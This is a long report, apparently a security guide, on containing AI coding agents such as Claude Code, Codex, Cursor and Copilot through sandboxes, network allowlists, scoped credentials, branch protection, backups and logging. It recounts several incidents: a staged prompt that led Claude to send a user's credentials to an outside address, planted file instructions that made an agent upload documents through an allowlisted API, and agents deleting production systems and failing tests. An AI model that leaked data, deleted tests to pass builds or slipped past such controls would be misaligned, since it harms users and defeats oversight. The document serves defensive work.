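*How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped it, such as blocking the outside address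 or keeping the credentials file out of reach. Newer models may refuse more often, but a model will sometimes still be unable to tell that its user has been fooled.

### How a sandbox limits a command

A program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox makes the kernel block some of these calls.

On macOS, Codex, Claude Code and Cursor all use the built-in Seatbelt sandbox. The harness writes a profile of what a command may do, then starts the command under it. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that the profile also covers every program the command starts. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome still relies on it. Cursor chose Seatbelt because containers would run only Linux programs, virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory, and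 Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run.

Linux has several separate mechanisms, which Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, sets out:

- Bubblewrap gives a command its own restricted view of the computer, with only certain folders visible and, if desired, no network.
- seccomp filters system calls, so the kernel refuses dangerous ones.
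- Landlock restricts which files and folders a process can use.

OpenAI's Codex uses bubblewrap and seccomp by default. Cursor uses Landlock and seccomp, with bubblewrap as a fallback, and Claude Code uses bubblewrap. On Windows, Codex has a native sandbox, while Claude Code's works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows. Some agents have no sandbox on any system. *Harness Engineering* found none in Mistral's Vibe as of July 2026.

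Suppose Codex runs `npm test`, and a badly written test tries to delete a folder in the developer's home directory. The harness can check only the text `npm test`, which looks harmless. The kernel blocks the deletion because the folder is outside the permitted area, and the model receives the error in the test output.

A team can add to Codex's default writable roots, which are the folders a command can change. OpenAI (2026) shows one of its own configurations, which adds `~/development`. This is convenient for work that spans several repositories, but one mistaken command could then damage every project in that folder.

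Some sandboxes keep certain paths read-only even inside a writable root. Codex protects `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents`. Cursor protects only certain parts of `.git`, including the configuration file and the hooks folder, which contains scripts that Git runs automatically. A command that could write there might leave a script that later runs outside the sandbox. Protecting all of `.git` is safer, but then an ordinary commit needs approval. The sandbox in GitHub Copilot's command-line tool leaves the whole `.git` folder writable, according to GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings*.

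### What a sandbox leaves open

Because most sandboxes restrict reading much less than writing, a command may still be able to read the cloud logins in the home directory. Anthropic gives an example that closes most of this gap in Claude Code by blocking the home directory and then allowing the project:

```json
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
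    }
  }
}
```

A team that uses this will probably have to add exceptions, since many language tools keep their packages in the home directory. OpenAI's Codex has permission profiles, still in beta, that can make every `.env` file in a project unreadable to commands.

Claude Code's file tools, hooks and MCP servers run outside its sandbox. A developer can run them all in one sandbox by starting Claude Code through Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate program that was still a research preview in the latest documentation. Copilot's command-line tool runs local MCP servers inside its sandbox by default.

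Most sandboxes can also be bypassed. If Claude Code's sandbox causes a command to fail, the agent can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and the request goes through the normal permission checks. Copilot has a similar option, on by default, and the same prompt lets the developer turn off the sandbox for the rest of the session. The sandbox is meant to compensate for developers' fatigue, but a tired developer can approve such a request and remove that protection. Both tools let an organisation disable these bypasses, so that a blocked command stays blocked unless someone changes the configuration.

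*Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code. Now What?* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) analysed 14 sandbox products and found that every type could fail and that people had already exploited gaps in several released agents.

Willison complains that sandbox products are rarely documented well enough to show how far to trust them, which is a good reason to test them. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark that runs coding agents under strict limits, checks before each run that forbidden operations and attempts to get around the limits fail, and that permitted operations still work. A team can do a simpler version by hand. For example, Codex has a command that runs any program in its sandbox, so a developer can use it to try writing a file outside the project and see whether that fails.

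### Containers, virtual machines and cloud sessions

A virtual machine isolates an agent more strongly than a container does because it has its own kernel instead of sharing the host computer's. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares these options for Claude Code, and most of the comparison applies to other agents.

| Environment | What runs inside | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
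| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the programs they start | Often most files for reading; tools that run outside it | Little setup, but some programs fail |
| Container | Usually the harness and all its tools | Any folder or credential the team passes in | Docker or similar, and an image to maintain |
| Local virtual machine | A complete operating system | Shared folders and any credentials passed in | More memory, slower starts and the most setup |
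| Vendor's cloud machine | A complete operating system, away from the developer's computer | Services the session can reach | Some company logins and internal services won't work |

Anthropic says to use bypass mode only inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime, because the built-in sandbox doesn't cover enough. These boundaries protect only what is outside them. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a development container, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including Codex's login.

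Stronger isolation can also hide the agent from the people responsible for security. Companies often install software that monitors each computer for suspicious programs. When Anthropic put its desktop agent, Cowork, in a virtual machine, that software could no longer monitor the agent. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but admits this isn't the same as live monitoring.

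Anthropic's experience is another reason to use standard components. The established virtual machine and container software held up across its products, but a proxy it had written itself failed. A team that builds its own sandbox should expect similar problems.

### Do sandboxes break ordinary work?

Sandboxes break some development work. Betts and colleagues found that many commands need unexpected privileges, even for basic builds and tests. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and neither does `watchman`, a file-watching program that some test tools use. On Linux, a command in Copilot's sandbox can't connect directly to a development server running on the same computer.

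Installation can also be awkward, because recent versions of Ubuntu block a feature that bubblewrap needs. OpenAI's *Sandbox* gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the computer. Anthropic's instructions take a few more lines but exempt only bubblewrap.

Agents can also handle a sandbox badly. In Cursor's tests, agents kept retrying a blocked command without changing anything. After Cursor changed the error messages to name the restriction that blocked the command, the agents recovered much more often.

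Overall, though, sandboxes seem to cause fewer interruptions than they prevent. Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. Both figures come from vendors promoting the feature, and neither includes the time developers spent fixing commands that failed. The baseline in both is an agent that prompts often. A developer already in bypass mode sees no prompts, so they would notice only the failed commands.

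When a command fails in the sandbox, granting access to the one folder or address it needs is more sensible than running the command outside the sandbox, and Microsoft recommends this approach. If a program such as Docker can't run in the sandbox at all, running the whole session in a container or virtual machine is better than continually adding exceptions.

### Which network addresses a command can reach

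Blocking the network altogether is the most dependable way to prevent leaks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends denying access unless a task requires a named address. It notes that this also makes tests more reliable, because a test that calls a live service may fail when the service changes. For tasks that depend on a service, it suggests using a controlled substitute or recorded responses.

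Most projects have to download packages, so teams usually need an allowlist, a list of permitted addresses. *Sandlock* (2026) notes that bubblewrap and similar tools can't apply rules to individual hosts. The harness therefore sends the sandbox's traffic through a proxy that forwards requests only to permitted addresses.

On a developer's computer, Codex blocks network access by default, and Cursor allows connections to addresses on its built-in list. Copilot's local sandbox, which GitHub (2026) released as a public preview in June, allows connections to any internet address.

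GitHub's default lets an agent install packages, push a branch and open a pull request without any configuration. It protects files from damage but does little to stop a command from sending out any data it can read. In Copilot's command-line tool, adding one "allow" rule reverses the default and blocks nearly every address not on the allow list.

In Codex, setting `network_access = true` lets commands reach the whole internet, because the feature that applies domain rules is separate and off by default. A developer who wants to allow only the package registry has to turn on both settings.

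Cloud agents also differ in their default internet access. Codex keeps its cloud agent offline, while Claude Code's can reach a list of package registries and other development sites. Cursor gives its cloud agents internet access and warns that planted instructions could cause one to upload code.

#### Why a broad allowlist is weak

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* includes a ready-made list of 71 domains for Codex's cloud version, called "Common dependencies". The list includes `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`. Package registries and code-hosting sites provide software downloads, but many also accept uploads from anyone who opens an account. PromptArmor, a security company, says researchers have shown that data can leak through domains on this list.

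Anthropic's Cowork needs the company's API, so the API's address was on the allowlist. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload a user's documents to someone else's account at the same address. The proxy let the traffic through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic now regards each allowlist entry as a "capability grant", since it permits everything the service at that address can do. Its proxy now also checks that requests carry the session's own credential.

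A company can narrow a list in several ways. It can run its own package mirror, a server that downloads packages from public registries and passes them on, and allow the agent to reach only that. Codex's cloud version can limit requests to the types normally used for reading. This makes large uploads harder but breaks some legitimate tools, such as `git fetch`, which normally sends a POST request. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* describes a sandbox that checks which program is making the connection, so a team could let `git` reach GitHub without letting every script do the same.

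A list of allowed domains takes upkeep. OpenAI says that finding the right domains may take "some trial and error", and a blocked download can look like a broken build. Inside OpenAI, Codex can reach expected addresses without approval, can't reach a few prohibited ones, and needs approval for the rest. The security team therefore doesn't have to predict every address, but some approval prompts return.

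### Credentials

OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out that storing a password in a secrets manager doesn't help if the manager copies it into the agent's environment. The agent should have only credentials whose misuse the team could tolerate.

Giving the agent its own identity, such as a separate cloud role or service account, lets the team grant it fewer rights than the developer has, distinguish its actions in the provider's logs, and revoke its access without locking the developer out. Anthropic does something similar in Cowork, where each session gets a limited token that Anthropic can revoke separately from the user's. Anthropic hasn't settled whether agents in general should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users. Separate identities also mean more accounts to create, review and remove.

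Short-lived tokens mainly protect against theft, because a stolen token soon stops working. They do little against accidents. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so a token that expired after an hour would not have prevented it. Limiting what a token can do helps in both cases.

For many tasks, an agent needs only read access. Anthropic says it can deploy an agent with read-only database access far more widely than one that can write to production. But an agent with read-only access can still leak customer records, so the team should give it access only to the tables it needs.

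The layer that enforces read-only access also matters. OpenAI's internal rules let Codex run `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs` without approval, because these commands only inspect a cluster. But the harness enforces those rules, so a mistake in them could let a deletion through if the login behind `kubectl` can delete applications. If the login were read-only, the cluster would reject the deletion.

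#### Plan without apply

Infrastructure permissions divide naturally between planning changes and applying them. The agent can have a cloud role that reads the existing infrastructure, which is enough for `terraform plan`. The deployment pipeline holds the role that `terraform apply` needs, and uses it only after a person approves the plan.

Under this arrangement, the command that destroyed the DataTalks.Club course platform would have failed, because AWS would have refused the agent's requests to delete anything. The arrangement also slows work, because every experiment has to go through the pipeline. A separate cloud account with no production data solves much of that problem. The plan role also needs care, because Terraform's state file can contain passwords in plain text.

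#### Keeping the real credential elsewhere

An agent can use a credential without holding it. In Copilot's local sandbox, `git` gets a placeholder instead of the developer's credential. When a request leaves the sandbox, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real credential, but only for the original host and repository. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes a similar proxy for GitHub, which also blocks pushes to any branch except the session's current one.

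This prevents the agent from copying the credential, but not from misusing it. If the real token can delete a repository and the proxy forwards the agent's delete request, the repository will be deleted. The placeholder also protects only the credentials it replaces. By default, Copilot's command-line sandbox lets commands read the settings of other developer tools, including any package-registry tokens stored there. Developers can turn off this access, but private packages may then fail to install.

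Codex's cloud version removes secrets before the agent starts. But according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so the agent can still read a password that someone enters as a variable rather than a secret. If a setup script saves a secret to a file, that copy presumably remains too. Removing secrets also prevents the agent from running tests that need them, and the team may have to write substitutes for the services involved.

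### Branches, reviews and deployments

A protected branch is one where the Git server restricts changes by both people and agents. The team can require every change to arrive as a pull request with passing tests and approval from someone other than the author. The server checks these conditions itself, so they apply even if the agent ran in bypass mode.

The protection depends on the credential the agent uses to push. Many developers on small teams are administrators of their repositories, and an agent using an administrator's token may be able to skip the rules or change them. Giving the agent a token without administrator rights fixes this. The agent's identity also matters on teams that want two people to read each change. If the agent opens a pull request under its own account, the developer who gave it the task might count as the independent reviewer, in which case only one person may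 have read the change.

Required tests catch mistakes only if the agent can't weaken them unnoticed. An agent told to make the build pass might delete a failing test or edit the file that defines the pipeline. The team can require a particular person's approval for changes to test and pipeline files. Reviewers should also check for changes outside the repository, because a pull request won't show that the agent changed a cloud setting.

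*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends running each change in an isolated environment and using the result to decide whether the change can proceed. The idea is sound, but the author acknowledges that the supporting studies don't measure how much it helps.

The agent should also not have permission to deploy. The pipeline can hold the deployment credential and release only code that has met the branch's conditions. On a team that releases everything merged into the main branch, approving a merge also approves the deployment, and reviewers need to know this. Other teams add a second approval just before release. Either way, people have to read the changes, and an agent that opens ten pull requests a day can wear out its reviewers just as approval prompts do, so teams can reserve the strictest review for risky areas such as database migrations, payments and login code.

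### Deletion protection and backups

Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. Microsoft advises people to recover using the affected service's own controls, so those controls have to be in place before an agent causes damage.

Deletion protection is much stronger if the agent's role lacks the right to turn it off. It normally protects the database itself but not its contents, so an agent with write access could still empty every table. It also makes it harder to delete test environments that the team creates and destroys every day, which is a reason to use it only in production.

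A backup covers both kinds of loss, provided the same mistake can't destroy it. A live replica isn't a backup, because it copies a deletion within seconds. Snapshots in the same cloud account are better, but they can disappear along with the database, as Grigorev's did. It is safer to copy backups to a second account that neither the agent nor the developers' everyday logins can change. The production account can add copies there but can't remove them.

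The backup schedule determines how much data the team can lose. If a backup runs at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the team loses 15 hours of data. Many databases can also keep a continuous record of changes, which would allow a restore to 4:59 p.m., but the team should check whether that record would survive the deletion of the database.

An untested backup may turn out to be incomplete, or to need a password that nobody can find. A proper test restores the backup to a separate environment, compares the data with the original and records how long the restore took. Testing takes staff time, and storage in the second account costs money. That account also holds another copy of customers' personal data, which the company has to protect and eventually delete.

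### What the logs should record

Ordinary system logs can show that a program started, a file changed or a computer opened a connection, but not what the developer asked the agent to do. OpenAI says its security staff check Codex's logs for that when they get an alert about something unusual.

Suppose an alert shows that a developer's computer connected to the production database. Codex's records can include the request that started the session, the command the model proposed, whether a person or a setting approved it, what the command returned, and whether the network proxy allowed or blocked a connection. From these, an investigator may be able to tell in a few minutes whether the developer asked for the connection or the agent made it without being asked.

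Codex's export of these records is off by default. Even when someone turns it on, it leaves out users' prompts unless they change another setting, since prompts can contain source code and personal information. OpenAI includes prompts in its own logs. Without the prompts, an investigator can see what the agent did but may not know whether the user asked for it.

The records should go to a central system where neither the agent nor the developer can edit or delete them. Many companies already have one, called a SIEM, which collects security records from all their computers. Codex sends its events in batches and sends the last ones when it shuts down, so a crash could lose the final events of a session. Logs from the cloud provider and the database are a useful second source, especially if the agent has a separate identity there.

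Agent logs are sensitive because command output can contain passwords. The attackers in the Cursor marketplace incident found credentials in stored traces. A team should remove secrets before storing the logs, limit who can read them and set a date for deleting them. Anthropic warns that when planted text leads an agent to leak data through a permitted service, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

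## Which practices have public support?

Public authorities and vendors recommend broadly similar protections for AI agents, but nobody appears to have published measurements of how much harm most of these protections prevent. Human approval and automated review are the main exceptions, and the results for human approval are poor.

A practice can have three kinds of public support:

- **Recommendation:** a public authority or standards body advises organisations to use it. This shows that security specialists with no product to sell think it is wise.
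- **Adoption:** a vendor builds it into a product, or a company uses it in-house. This shows that people can get work done with it.
- **Measurement:** someone has published how much it changes an outcome, such as the share of dangerous actions that go ahead.

A practice can have a lot of one kind of support and none of another. Ten organisations can recommend a control that none of them has tested, and a company can adopt one because its customers expect it.

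### What six security agencies recommend

On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on AI agents. Its co-authors were the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The document, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), covers agents of all kinds, and its examples involve jobs like procurement and customer support. The agencies group the risks into five categories:

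- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its job requires, or an attacker steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the system is set up badly, for example by checking permissions once at startup and never again.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, such as turning off security updates to keep a server running.
- **Structure:** agents and tools depend on each other, so one error or compromised tool can affect the rest.
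- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which step caused a bad result, perhaps because the logs are incomplete or too long to read.

In one of their invented scenarios, an insider asks a coding agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because it has write access to the whole file system and nothing checks whether this person may delete logs. Since the request looks harmless, limiting the agent's access would be more dependable than relying on its judgement.

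The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them. They also want to prevent agents from changing their own privileges. A coding agent that runs under a developer's account usually fails to meet these recommendations from the start.

They advise that, by default, an agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. Claude Code's auto mode only partly follows this advice, because a blocked agent normally tries another method before the developer is asked.

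The agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions before they happen. Their examples are system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress", meaning traffic that leaves the organisation's network. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. They also recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy. For high-stakes actions, they want several agents to agree and a person to approve.

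They advise organisations to classify actions partly by how easily someone can undo them, and to have a way to roll them back. Until the field matures, they would put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

The agencies support all this with reasoning and scenarios, not measurements. They acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods can make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. For threat modelling, they refer readers to OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, including one for agent applications. But they caution that OWASP's 2025 list for language models may not cover attacks unique to agents.

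### Newer British advice and NIST's unfinished work

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published interim advice of its own on August 20, after several incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had sanctioned. Formal guidance will eventually replace it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, describes the recommendations, several of which are specific enough to compare with the coding tools:

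- Always run agents in a sandbox.
- Deny network access by default where possible, and allow only the connections the agent needs.
- Give each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, with credentials that last as short a time as is practical.
- Protect the logs, if possible so that nobody can alter them.
- Be able to stop an agent immediately, which may mean cutting off its network access and its connection to the model as well as ending the process.

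None of the local coding tools fully meets this standard by default. Codex and Cursor run most commands in a sandbox, but in Claude Code and VS Code the sandbox is a separate setting. All four normally run under the developer's account, so they don't have identities of their own.

The NCSC also sets out four levels of network restriction. At the lowest, the agent can reach any address. At the highest, it has no external network access and uses a locally hosted model. Codex can't meet the highest level with OpenAI's hosted models, even if its commands run offline, because the harness still has to send the conversation to OpenAI.

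The NCSC recommends telling an agent when to stop and ask, and repeating critical instructions during long tasks in case the agent loses them when it condenses the conversation. But it warns organisations not to "rely on prompting alone".

An agent can stay within its permissions and still write insecure code. In March, the NCSC warned that AI-generated code posed "intolerable risks" for many organisations, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. Vibe coding means having a model write software with little or no human review. NCSC head Richard Horne called for tools that don't introduce or spread vulnerabilities, as Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* reports. A sandbox won't stop an agent from writing a login page with a security hole, so somebody has to find the hole before release.

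The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hasn't finished its guidance on agents. It is preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular types of AI system. Coding assistants are one example of the single-agent type, according to Digital Health Insights. In January, NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) placed the volume on agents last of five, with the whole series due to be final in 2027. On October 20, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, still listed the agent overlays as proposals. The new name follows an executive order that tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The overlays will be voluntary, and NIST describes them as a starting point.

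NIST has also asked for comments on agent security. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report wide agreement that established security principles still apply but need adapting. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, respondents most often recommended least privilege, isolation and "runtime governance" (controls that operate while the agent runs). Supporters of this combination included the security company Palo Alto and the monitoring company Splunk. Both companies know the subject well, but they also sell products that provide some of these controls, so their support is weaker evidence than a disinterested group's would be.

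### What companies do themselves

GitLab's *AI-Assisted Development Playbook* tells the company's own teams to put rules for coding agents into the automated checks that run on every change, because "Prompts are suggestions." One check fails if the number of tests drops, since agents sometimes delete a failing test to make the build pass. A team can override the check with a label.

GitLab also recommends context files, and its sample AGENTS.md includes a rule against editing database migrations unless someone explicitly asks. But GitLab says elsewhere in the playbook that if an agent can break a rule and still pass the checks, the rule doesn't exist. By that standard, the migration rule needs an automated check or a required reviewer to enforce it.

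At GitLab, the agent works without human intervention, and people review the result before it is merged. The playbook's main success story is a codebase of 135,000 lines, 95% of it AI-generated, which four engineers built in two weeks through 259 merge requests (GitLab's term for pull requests). If they shared the reviewing equally over ten working days, each would have had to review six or seven merge requests, or roughly 3,400 lines, per day. It's hard to see how anyone could read that much code closely while also directing agents. GitLab credits the project's success to automated checks and documentation that were in place from the first day, but it has no comparison with a similar project that lacked them.

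OpenAI describes a stricter arrangement for its own use of Codex, with a mandatory sandbox, restricted network access and logs for its security staff. It says everyday low-risk actions should go ahead without friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Amazon has required peer review for production access since the Kiro outage. These accounts show that large engineering organisations can work under such controls, but the companies don't report how many accidents the controls prevented.

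### What developers say they want

Developers seem to support human approval in principle. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing sensitive code, but 64% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 29% wanted the check-ins and often approved some actions without close review.

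This isn't necessarily a contradiction, since someone might skim a request to run tests and read a database migration line by line. But we can't tell from a survey answer in favour of check-ins how carefully the person would read them. People who favour check-ins also may not support a rule that a colleague must approve each production change, which takes up two people's time. More than half of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey wanted finer-grained controls, so many developers may prefer to choose which actions need approval.

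### How the practices compare

The table compares eleven practices. The recommendations come from the joint guidance and the interim UK advice that Turner describes. "None known" means that there appears to be no published measurement of the practice's effect with coding agents.

| Practice | Recommendation | Adoption | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Both | Limited tokens for each session in Anthropic's Cowork | None known |
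| Sandbox | Both; the UK says always | Default in Codex and Cursor | 40% fewer stops in Cursor and 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code; harm prevented, none known |
| Network allowlist | UK; the joint guidance suggests human approval for outgoing traffic | Default in Cursor and GitHub's cloud agent; OpenAI in-house | None known |
| Human approval | Both, for high-impact or higher-risk actions | Default in VS Code's Manual mode | Testers refused 14% of dangerous commands |
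| Automated review | Joint guidance, as a second agent; UK, as an extra safeguard | Default in most Claude Code sessions; recommended in Cursor | Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% to 94%, depending on the test |
| Hooks | Neither by name; the joint guidance recommends constraints that agents can't override | Available in all the main tools, but rare in public repositories | None known |
| Context files | Both recommend clear instructions, but not as the only control | GitLab in-house; common in configured repositories | No clear effect on task success; agents followed 54% of explicit instructions every time |
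| Pinned MCP packages | Joint guidance, as an approved list of tools and versions | Incomplete; about a quarter of setups with MCP servers had an unpinned package | None known |
| Code review | Joint guidance, as approval of high-impact outputs | GitLab before merging; GitHub's cloud agent before workflows run | None known |
| Logging | Both | OpenAI in-house; Codex's export is off by default | None known |
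| Rollback and backups | Joint guidance recommends rollback | File checkpoints in Claude Code; delayed deletion at Railway | None known |

Among the practices whose effects have not been measured, least privilege and logging have the widest official support. Network allowlists, pinned packages, hooks, code review and backups also have no measurements of their effects, at least for coding agents. The published figures for sandboxes cover only how often they spare developers an interruption.

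A practice can work even if no one has measured its effects. A team can test in a minute whether a read-only login blocks a deletion, and the result will be the same tomorrow. It is much harder to measure how many accidents read-only logins prevent across many teams, or how often annoyed developers give the agent a more powerful login.

Serious accidents are probably too rare for a small study to show whether a control reduces them. Suppose one developer in 50 has a serious accident with an agent each year, and a control would halve that rate. Researchers would have to follow about 2,300 developers with the control and 2,300 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few organisations other than large vendors could run such a study.

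The usual definitions of a security incident can also exclude damage done by agents. In a March filing to NIST, Anthropic (2026) pointed out that NIST defines a cybersecurity incident partly as an event that occurs "without lawful authority". Damage that an agent causes while using access its user granted arguably doesn't qualify. At DataTalks.Club, for example, Grigorev let the agent run the command that destroyed the course platform, so a security team using this definition might not record the loss as an incident. Anthropic wants NIST to develop terms for such failures, and says there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving.

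Measurement would be useful even when the reasoning for a practice seems sound, as with pinning packages. Pinning keeps out a malicious new release, but it also delays security fixes, and nobody has shown which effect is larger for MCP servers. It gives little protection against changes to a remote server, whose operator can alter the tool after the team has approved it. Anthropic's filing describes locally installed tools as pinned to a version the user can inspect, but the unpinned packages that Kapner and colleagues found suggest that this is too optimistic for many real setups.

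Hooks have the weakest support in the table. The joint guidance doesn't mention them, and Microsoft warns developers not to treat a custom hook as a universal permission check or a complete audit trail. A team can still have a good reason to write one, such as to block migrations on a production database, but it would be relying on its own tests.

### Can human approval work as a policy?

The agencies want a person to approve risky actions, but Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and in Anthropic's study testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven. The agencies issued their joint guidance three months before Anthropic published those figures, so they couldn't have taken them into account. The British summary of the guidance did acknowledge that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC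 Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

The two sides are closer than these figures suggest. The joint guidance calls for approval only of high-impact actions, not every command. In its filing, Anthropic argues against requiring approval of each intermediate step because the person "might as well do the task directly". But it also wants people to set the direction, review the results and step in when something goes wrong, and it recommends human review of high-stakes production changes.

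Both positions are compatible with requiring fewer approvals, for more consequential actions. Suppose a developer gets 60 routine prompts a week and spends ten seconds on each, or ten minutes in total. If a sandbox and an automated reviewer handled those prompts, the developer could instead spend five minutes on each of the week's two production changes.

Making approval requests rare probably won't be enough to make people careful, since the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The requests also have to show what will change. Nobody appears to have tested whether developers catch more bad production changes when approvals are rare and come with a diff or a plan, so the case for such approvals is a reasonable inference from other evidence.

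#### Where the conflict remains

The agencies and vendors still differ over who decides when an action needs human approval. Under the joint guidance, designers or operators decide in advance. In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic's designers write general instructions, but a reviewer model applies them to each action. A team that sets an "ask" rule for `terraform apply` clearly meets the agencies' condition, but one that leaves the command to the reviewer arguably doesn't.

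According to Microsoft, some calls to a tool in Copilot sessions may run without anyone confirming them, even when an organisation's policy excludes that tool from automatic approval. An organisation that promises its customers human approval should check that the approval prompt appears.

Network access is another point of conflict. If a team took the agencies' example of network egress literally, a person would have to approve every package download, and the developer would soon be clicking through prompts again. The later UK advice is more practical because it lets an agent use an allowlist and suggests manual approval for connections outside the agreed boundaries. OpenAI does much the same internally.

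For high-stakes actions, the agencies want a person as well as automated checks. The tester study gives little support for this, because people caught very little that the automated reviewer had missed. However, the study didn't cover someone focused on reviewing a single migration.

Approval is also meant to make somebody responsible, which miss rates don't measure. The agencies want organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, and the NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent's activity. That is sensible, but if a person has ten seconds to approve a command they don't understand, their approval gives the organisation someone to blame without making an accident any less likely.

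Vendors and security agencies also have different incentives. Vendors sell more when agents can work longer without stopping. Security agencies aren't affected when developers lose time, but they may face criticism if an agent damages a public service. In August, after an incident involving an AI agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and have a person review, approve and monitor what they do.

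The limit to low-risk tasks may be the hardest part of the official advice for software companies to follow, because many already use agents on production codebases. The agencies don't say whether this counts as low-risk. A team could reasonably treat an edit on a separate branch as low-risk because it is easy to discard, as long as the agent can't merge or deploy it. That would be much harder to justify for an agent that can migrate a live database.

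## What would a full stack look like for one team?

By the rough estimates below, a hypothetical team of 30 engineers could set up every layer in about 60 hours. Its agents would still do something harmful about once a month, so the team should start with credentials and backups, the controls that limit the damage. Two companies have described real deployments that such a team could borrow from.

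### Two documented deployments

In May 2026, OpenAI published parts of its internal Codex configuration. Its managed `requirements.toml` file permits only the read-only and workspace-write sandbox modes, so nobody can choose full access. An ordinary configuration file turns on the automated reviewer, so employees may be able to change that setting.

For example, the network policy described earlier allows OpenAI's own domains and blocks `pastebin.com`, a public text-sharing site. The command rules cover pull requests as well as the `kubectl` commands, letting Codex list and view them without asking. Employees must log in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which puts their Codex activity in its compliance logs.

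When security software flags something Codex did, an AI agent analyzes the Codex logs for the security staff. OpenAI also uses the logs to find out how often the sandbox blocks or prompts, and therefore which settings need adjusting.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 employees in February and later used managed settings to make auto mode the default. According to Vorwerck, its staff had previously kept lists of approved commands by hand. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering, made one change to the reviewer so that it doesn't approve actions that contact other people, such as emails and Slack messages. Garner's engineers also share a standard set of skills that takes an agent from researching a task to writing the code. Magnussen said it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without telemetry (usage records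 sent to a central system).

OpenAI relies heavily on limits around the agent, while Garner's account is mostly about the reviewer, shared workflows and monitoring. Both accounts come from the company that sells the tool, and neither covers database backups or reports how many accidents happened before and after.

### The invented team's choices

The 30 engineers maintain a web service written in JavaScript, with customer records in a database on Amazon Web Services (AWS). They manage their servers with Terraform, and their pipeline releases every change that reaches the main branch on GitHub. Everyone has a Mac and uses Claude Code on a Team plan with default settings, so auto mode is on and the sandbox is off. Each engineer's AWS login can change production.

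The setup times are guesses.

| Order | Layer | Choice | Setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credential issuer | Everyday AWS logins can't change production; only the pipeline has the production database password | 16 hours |
| 1 | Production system | Deletion protection, backups in a second account, and one test restore | 12 hours |
| 2 | Operating system | Sandbox on, with two network domains allowed | 12 hours |
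| 3 | Repository and pipeline | No direct or forced pushes to main; a second engineer approves each merge, and each migration before it runs | 6 hours |
| 4 | Reviewer | Auto mode as the default, bypass mode off | 2 hours |
| 5 | Harness | Three deny rules, one ask rule and one hook | 4 hours |
| 6 | Log | Records of tool calls and approvals in a central system | 8 hours |
| Any time | Model | A short CLAUDE.md with test commands and a rule against production migrations | 1 hour |

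The layers are ordered roughly by how much protection each adds per hour of work. Credentials and backups come first because they protect the database whichever tool or permission mode an engineer uses, and excess access played a part in all four accidents described earlier. Logs come last because they rarely prevent accidents.

The team turns off bypass mode only after the sandbox works, although the change takes only minutes and could arguably go first. Engineers who lose bypass mode while their ordinary commands are failing may look for a worse workaround.

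### The configuration
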